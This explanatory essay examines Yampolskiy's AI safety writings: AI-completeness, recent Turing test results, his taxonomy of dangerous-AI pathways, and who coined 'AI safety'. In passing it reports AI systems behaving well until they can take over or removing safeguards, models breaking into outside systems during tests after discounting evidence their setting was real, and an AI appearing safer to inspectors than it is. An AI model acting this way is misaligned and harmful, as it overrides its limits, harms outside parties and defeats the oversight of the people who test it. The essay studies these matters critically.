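Yampolskiy classified programming as AI-hard because each message from the judge in a Turing Test can be turned into an assignment to write a program whose reply is indistinguishable from an average person's. He did not classify it as AI-complete, because it also includes assignments that are beyond people, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test". His paper on CAPTCHAs nevertheless lists writing a program with human-level intelligence as AI-complete. The same paper notes that this task is "currently too hard for people", which would disqualify it by his own definition.

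### Machines that passed a short test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Across the 1,023 games they analysed, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen in only 23% of its games, so interrogators could generally spot a weak machine.

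Both language models needed instructions to play a character. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. The character was a subdued 19-year-old who liked video games, mostly replied in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. This illustrates the gap in Yampolskiy's proof, since the models did better when they hid what they could do. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate.

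If passing the Turing test meant being able to solve every problem people can solve, models that pass it could also do people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. The best published score in November 2026 was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

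This does not refute Yampolskiy's argument, which assumes a judge who may ask anything. Jones and Bergen's median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, too short for a judge to commission a freelance project, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The results do show that the short test is not AI-complete. Turing himself suggested five minutes, so Yampolskiy's theorem applies to a longer and harder test than the one Turing described.

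Stricter conditions seem to make the test harder. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found that a model could pass when people chatted only with it for two minutes. It failed when testers spent five minutes comparing it with a human and earned a bonus for the right answer. Several conditions changed at once, so the extra three minutes may not be why it failed. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group discussions from AI-generated ones, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect on their success. However, more time mainly helps a judge by letting them set problems, which someone reading a finished discussion cannot do.

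Rahimov and colleagues suggest letting judges ask for presentations, websites and online orders. Such a test would resemble the Remote Labor Index more than a chat, and would be closer to what Yampolskiy assumed. In 13 months, machines went from completing almost none of the Index's projects to completing two in five.

### Whether "what humans can solve" is a class

Yampolskiy's definitions use the vocabulary of complexity theory, but "what humans can solve" is not a complexity class. NP contains problems with inputs of any length, and "polynomial time" describes how the work grows as the inputs get longer, but a person can handle only inputs of limited length. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), doubted that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of any length, because human conversational capacity has a limit.

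He pointed out that if conversations have a maximum length, a table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass the test. The table would be finite, though too large to fit inside the observable universe. For a finite set of inputs, some fixed number of steps is always enough, so whether a conversion takes polynomial time no longer separates hard problems from easy ones. The argument that excluded chess would also exclude the Turing test, because a conversation of limited length holds limited information.

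Yampolskiy could reply that the people in his oracle have unlimited time and paper. They could then carry out any algorithm by hand, and the AI problems would be all the problems a computer can solve in principle. That class has no complete member. If it had one, a time limit for solving that problem would give a time limit for every other problem in the class, but some solvable problems provably exceed any such limit.

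What belongs to the class also changes over time. In 2012 nobody could write a program that passed the Turing test, but by 2025 people could write one that passed the five-minute version. These objections apply less to Shahaf and Amir's approach, because their model takes a person's abilities as given instead of trying to define everything humanity can do.

Yampolskiy's idea holds up better as a rule of thumb. If a task can include any question a person might ask, doing all of it requires general intelligence, though doing a useful part of it may not. This rule might even have helped persuade the review boards to look more closely at language models, because a judge's question can be part of the text a model has to continue, and the continuation is then the answer.

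### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

After classifying AI problems, Yampolskiy classified AI dangers in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorted them by when a system becomes dangerous and what makes it so, which gave eight pathways. The letters and examples below are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | a. Someone builds a weapon or criminal tool, or sabotages the code or training data. | b. Hackers alter a safe system, or users order it to do harm. |
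| By mistake | c. The design has bugs or goals that do not match human values. | d. The system misunderstands a command, or hidden flaws come to light. |
| From the environment | e. The system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal. | f. A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly. |
| Independently | g. A self-improving AI develops goals of its own as it grows. | h. A superhuman AI removes its safeguards, or behaves well until it can take over. |

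Yampolskiy thought that machines becoming self-aware and rebelling, as in films, was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He ranked deliberate malice as the worst danger, because someone who designs an AI to do harm can build in every other kind of fault. He added that sceptics who expect AI never to become dangerous by accident have no answer to an AI designed to be dangerous.

That is a good reply to the sceptics, but the ranking is based only on the worst case. Malicious designers usually want to stay in control of what they build, so they have reason to avoid many of the other faults, whereas even the best-intentioned developer can make a mistake.

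Real failures can be hard to classify. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with Twitter users and soon became abusive. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, which would put Tay in category b. Yet Yampolskiy discussed IBM's Watson, which had picked up swearing from bad data, under category h.

Anthropic described a more serious case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents belong in the row for mistakes, probably under c, since the recklessness presumably came from training.

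### The timeline of failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 past AI failures, drawn largely from news reports and websites. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke about the company's software.) The failures run from 1959, when the General Problem Solver program failed to solve real-world problems, to 2016, when a self-driving car had a fatal accident. The list includes only failures of the intelligence that a system was meant to show, and only the first case of each kind. It leaves out hacking and other deliberate causes, although it includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated into posting abuse.

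The paper draws a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." It also predicts that failures will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability.

The list only weakly supports that prediction. The paper describes an exponential trend, and ten of the entries date from 2015 and 2016. But there are none between 1983 and 2010, more likely because recent stories were easier to find than because AI worked well throughout that period. The failures also don't become steadily more severe. The 1983 entry is an early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, and one of the 2016 entries is a Go program that lost a game.

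A longer list of failures today would not show whether the prediction was right, because far more people use AI and far more journalists report on it. If use grew a hundredfold while failures per use fell by 90%, there would still be ten times as many failures. Testing the prediction would require counting failures per use, with the same reporting rules throughout.

The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence about severity because they required capability. Tay could not have broken into a company's systems, however badly Microsoft configured it. The problem was not confined to Anthropic, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). These cases fit the prediction that more capable systems fail more seriously, but a handful of disclosed incidents cannot show that severity grows in proportion to capability.

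Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also argued that a single failure of a general AI could cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, since a bank can recover from most of them, but with a superintelligence the number would have to be zero. They thought this was unachievable because every security system eventually fails, a claim they called the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". The claim is an unproven generalisation from picked locks and cracked passwords.

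A failure is final only if the machine can also stop people from correcting it. A superintelligence may be able to do that, but it does not follow that every general AI could. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic was able to investigate its models and publish what they had done.

To show how hard safety is, the 2016 paper returns to the method of the 2012 papers. It suggests converting the problem of making an AGI safe into the problem of making a particular human safe, which millennia of education, law, religion and punishment have not solved. Such a conversion, if it works, would show only that a method for making people safe would also work for machines. Machines might still be easier to make safe, and the paper itself concedes that an AI's source code is simpler to change than a person's DNA. Ruling that out would require converting the problem of human safety into the problem of AGI safety.

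## How the 2011 paper came to mark the start of the field

Yampolskiy named a field "AI safety engineering" in a talk in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Popular histories of AI safety often begin with this talk, and they tend to merge the naming with two other claims, that he coined the term "AI safety" and that he founded the field that now goes by that term. Nobody has shown that he was the first to write "AI safety", and research on the subject was more than a decade old when he spoke.

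### The long name and the short one

The title of the 2011 paper includes the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and the expanded version announces the new field by name. Nobody appears to dispute that Yampolskiy coined the full phrase.

The short form, "AI safety", is less clear. In the abstract, Yampolskiy proposed "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". Safety engineering was already an established discipline, and he wanted to apply it to AI. "AI safety engineering" therefore means safety engineering for AI, and a reader gets "AI safety" from it only by grouping the first two words instead of the last two.

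Yampolskiy himself made the most detailed claim to the short form. In 2016 he and Spellchecker wrote that Yampolskiy had coined both the long name and its "shorthand notation" in 2010, a year before the talk. They allowed that someone might have used the phrase informally before then, but said that, to the best of their knowledge, he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and the one who made it popular. They added in a footnote that "Safe AI" goes back at least to 1995, when M. Rodd used it in the title of an article in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

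The caution is sensible because engineers had talked about reactor safety and aviation safety for decades. Anyone worried about AI could have written "AI safety" without thinking they had invented a term, and several people may have done so independently. A single dated example from before 2010 would refute the claim. Such an example is most likely to be in the mailing lists, forums and papers of the people around the Singularity Institute, who had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI since 2000. Nobody who credits Yampolskiy with the term mentions looking there.

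By March 2012, five months after the talk, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, was using "AI safety" without explaining it or crediting anyone. He applied it to Asimov's laws and to the founding of the institute. People there may have quickly picked up the phrase from Yampolskiy, since his co-author Fox was one of the institute's research associates, but it is at least as likely that they were already using it.

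### Who repeats the claim

The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) states that Yampolskiy "literally coined the term", but gives no evidence. Its author worked in the communications office of the university, which employs Yampolskiy and so has an interest in the claim.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, gave Yampolskiy its Guardian Award in 2025. The foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) bases the claim in its title on the 2011 paper alone. That paper is evidence that he used the phrase, but not that he was the first to use it. The foundation also had a reason to present its prizewinner favorably.

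An online encyclopedia's biography of Yampolskiy also repeats the claim, which makes it look better supported than it is. The biography cites a 2024 interview published by the University of Louisville and an article in Business Insider. The foundation's announcement shares whole phrases with the biography and links to the same interview. These are hardly three independent sources, and none offers evidence beyond the 2011 paper and his employer's statements about him.

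The same organisations are more careful about who founded the field. The University of Louisville calls Yampolskiy one of the first computer scientists to do formal research on AI safety, and the Lifeboat Foundation calls him "a founding researcher", but neither says that he started the field by himself.

### Research before 2011

Yampolskiy himself did not claim that the 2011 paper started the field. When he names the new field, he immediately adds that some concrete work in it has already begun, and cites papers from 1998, 2003 and 2004 by the computer scientist Diana Gordon, later Diana Spears. He also describes keeping a superintelligence in sealed hardware as a common theme of "AI safety research". He traces that idea to Eric Drexler's 1986 work and mentions Bostrom's 2008 proposal for an AI that only answers questions.

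Gordon's research came close to the challenge that Yampolskiy later set, though her agents were far simpler than a machine that redesigns itself for thousands of generations. She studied how to check that a software agent still meets its safety requirements after learning has changed it. Checking everything again each time is slow, so her method, incremental reverification, rechecks only what the change could have affected. In 2014 MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, recommended extending this method to more complex systems.

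Organisations devoted to the subject also existed before 2011. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in Oxford in 2005. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal.

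The chronology's entries for 2011 include a survey of experts on when human-level AI would arrive and the founding of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but nothing by Yampolskiy. He first appears in June 2015, with his book *Artificial Superintelligence*.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a scholarly history, similarly places 2011 well inside an era rather than at the start of one. It divides thought about AI and human survival into three eras. The first was a period of speculation that lasted until about 2000. The second brought more rigorous work based on decision theory, which the history describes mainly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and culminated in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The third began soon afterwards, when money and researchers arrived.

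Both histories reflect a point of view. The *Timeline of AI safety* is more selective about events after 2000, according to its compilers, and for several older works it relies on MIRI's own list of what counts as earlier research. Burden et al. write only about dangers comparable to human extinction. A historian of engineering would choose different people and might give Yampolskiy a larger place.

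In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list 13 works that treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, and the article by Yampolskiy and Fox is one of only two from before 2018. This is some evidence that Yampolskiy was early in connecting the danger of superintelligence with an engineering discipline, though that is a much smaller achievement than founding the field.

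Naming a field is different from founding it. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, but the field was not defined until the 2005 symposium, when researchers met to work on the subject.

By that standard, AI safety was barely a field even three years after Yampolskiy's talk. In August 2014, MIRI distinguished between checking that an AI meets its specification and working out what a safe AGI's specification should be. It wrote that the second kind of work had no established subfield where a researcher could find open problems, places to publish, supervisors or colleagues. In 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated that about 100 people worldwide were working fully on controlling intelligent machines.

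### A quotation from the wrong year

People also often say that Yampolskiy listed past failures of AI systems in the 2011 talk and predicted more. An online encyclopedia entry on AI safety supports this by quoting a prediction that "the frequency and seriousness of such events" would keep rising as AI improved, and attributes it to the 2011 paper.

The words come from the introduction to the 2016 paper on AI failures, where "such events" refers to the previous sentence. In that sentence, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention market crashes caused by trading software, accidents involving self-driving cars, and chatbots that turned racist. Their footnotes point to the stock-market crash of 2010, a Tesla crash reported in May 2016, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016. Yampolskiy could not have had the last two in mind in 2011.

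The mistake probably happened because an editor of the encyclopedia swapped two references. The entry cites the 2016 paper for the introduction of the term and the 2011 paper for the quotation. In Thessaloniki too, Yampolskiy may have talked about earlier failures, but this quotation is not evidence that he did, and the abstracts of the 2011 paper and its expanded version do not mention any.

The error matters because the quotation makes the 2011 paper look like an empirical forecast that came true, made before self-driving cars had fatal accidents and before AI agents broke into companies. The forecast dates from 2016, when several of the failures had already happened. The 2011 paper's challenge was about machines that did not exist, which would have to prove their own safety.

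### How the phrase spread

Whoever used the phrase first, "AI safety" became the usual name for the field several years after the talk. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, dates its adoption to around 2015. He thinks people worried about human extinction chose the name to make their subject more respectable, because it also covered everyday problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

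Krueger's account is one insider's recollection, and he does not say where the phrase came from. Yampolskiy could still have coined it in 2010, since a community may adopt a term years after it first appears. But the account conflicts with the idea that an existing community took its name from the 2011 paper right away.

Yampolskiy's evidence fits Krueger's date. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited 11 web pages to show that "AI safety" had become the accepted name. The earliest with a date in its URL is MIRI's post of August 2014. Three others are dated between July and October 2015, and several more concern events of 2015 and 2016, such as research grants funded by Elon Musk and a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also reported that the usual names before "AI safety" were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term.

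A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 shows the change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called it "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and the open letter published that month called for "robust and beneficial" AI. By October, the institute's web page about the meeting had "AI safety conference" in its address. In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper focused on accidents caused by the poor design of real systems, so "AI safety" now included research that did not depend on superintelligence.

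The best evidence that Yampolskiy influenced any of this is MIRI's 2014 post, because it uses the full phrase "AI safety engineering", which two people are less likely to arrive at independently than "AI safety". But the post refers to Yampolskiy only once, for his 2012 discussion of how an AI confined to a box might find loopholes in its restrictions. It names Yudkowsky as one of the most vocal advocates of research on highly reliable AGI. MIRI may have taken the phrase from Yampolskiy and Fox, but it treated the research programme as its own.

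### Why the paper makes a convenient beginning

Popular histories of the field often start with an eight-page conference paper from 2011, even though the field had older organisations and better-known authors. This is partly because people looking for its origins search for the words "AI safety", which the paper's title resembles. They miss *Creating Friendly AI*, which dealt with much the same problem ten years earlier, because it used a name that later fell out of use.

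The paper is also easy to cite. It has an author with a university post, a publisher, page numbers, and a conference with a known date. Much of the earlier discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs, where it is hard to tell who started what. Many editors and journalists would not accept them as sources. The paper also states that it is proposing something new, while most early contributions to a field do not say that a field is beginning.

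Yampolskiy says he coined the term in 2010, and the printed paper is dated 2013. The Lifeboat Foundation calls the paper "a 2011 publication", but 2011 is the year of the talk.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

Yampolskiy took the name of an existing discipline but not its definition of safety. In safety science, which identifies hazards and reduces risk to an acceptable level, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain that this definition is dominant in industry and that international standards for electronic systems reflect it. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers often cannot eliminate risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries and uses.

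Engineers also judge safety for a particular use. A developer may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting. A reactor's safety case, for example, would not cover the same equipment on a ship. Fearnley and Habli trace this practice to the British nuclear industry more than 60 years ago.

Yampolskiy's standard was much stricter. In 2011 he asked for proof of safety, and in 2016 he and Spellchecker asked for zero successful attacks, a target they considered unachievable. An engineer who concluded that a target was impossible would normally ask what level of risk people could accept, or advise against building the machine.

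The best defence of the stricter standard is how severe an accident could be. Suppose an engineer accepts a one-in-a-million chance each year that a machine will kill one person, and weighs accidents by expected deaths. For an accident that would kill eight billion people, the same rule allows a yearly chance of about one in eight quadrillion, which nobody could demonstrate by testing. On this view, Yampolskiy was applying the engineers' own reasoning to an extreme case, and "zero" is a reasonable approximation of the acceptable risk.

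But a proof could not establish that figure either, because the chance of a mistake in its assumptions would be far greater than one in eight quadrillion. Anyone who takes the calculation literally should therefore oppose building the machine at all. Yampolskiy has since moved in this direction. The University of Louisville reports that he wants developers to pause work on superintelligence until they can assure its safety, "if that ever occurs", and to concentrate on narrow AI.

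Another reason he doubts that ordinary safety engineering would work is that there is no single setting in which to judge a general system. MIRI made this argument in 2014. People will want to use a general AI for more and more purposes, so its designers can't write a complete specification or build a test environment that matches all its later uses. An AI might also learn what its inspectors look for and appear safer than it is. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accepted that software engineers' methods for building and testing individual parts would still be useful. They rejected beta testing, in which outside users try a nearly finished product and report faults, because releasing a superintelligence to find its faults could be fatal.

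These are good objections to certifying a superintelligence with today's methods, but they are weaker objections to using those methods on present systems. A company can limit what a model may do, monitor it in that use, and withdraw it if it fails. When Anthropic argued in 2026 that the risk from its models was low, and METR examined the argument, both applied the standard of acceptable risk rather than the one Yampolskiy proposed.

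Fearnley and Habli argue that as AI has advanced, the meaning of "safety" has expanded from harm to health, property and the environment to include injustice, emotional wellbeing and human extinction. Krueger describes a change in the opposite direction, from extinction to car crashes. Both can be right, because Fearnley and Habli follow the engineers' word "safety", while Krueger follows the phrase "AI safety" as used by people who were worried about extinction from the start. Yampolskiy's 2011 paper supports Krueger on this point, since it applied the word to superintelligence years before the chatbots and recommendation systems that Fearnley and Habli discuss as causes of the expansion.

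Some researchers now want to define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering that uses that discipline's methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude work that clearly belongs to the field, including theoretical arguments about the goals of intelligent machines and proposals for governing research. This definition would also exclude much of Yampolskiy and Fox's article, which argues from the Gandhi's pill thought experiment and a mathematical model of perfect intelligence, and makes a review board its most practical proposal.
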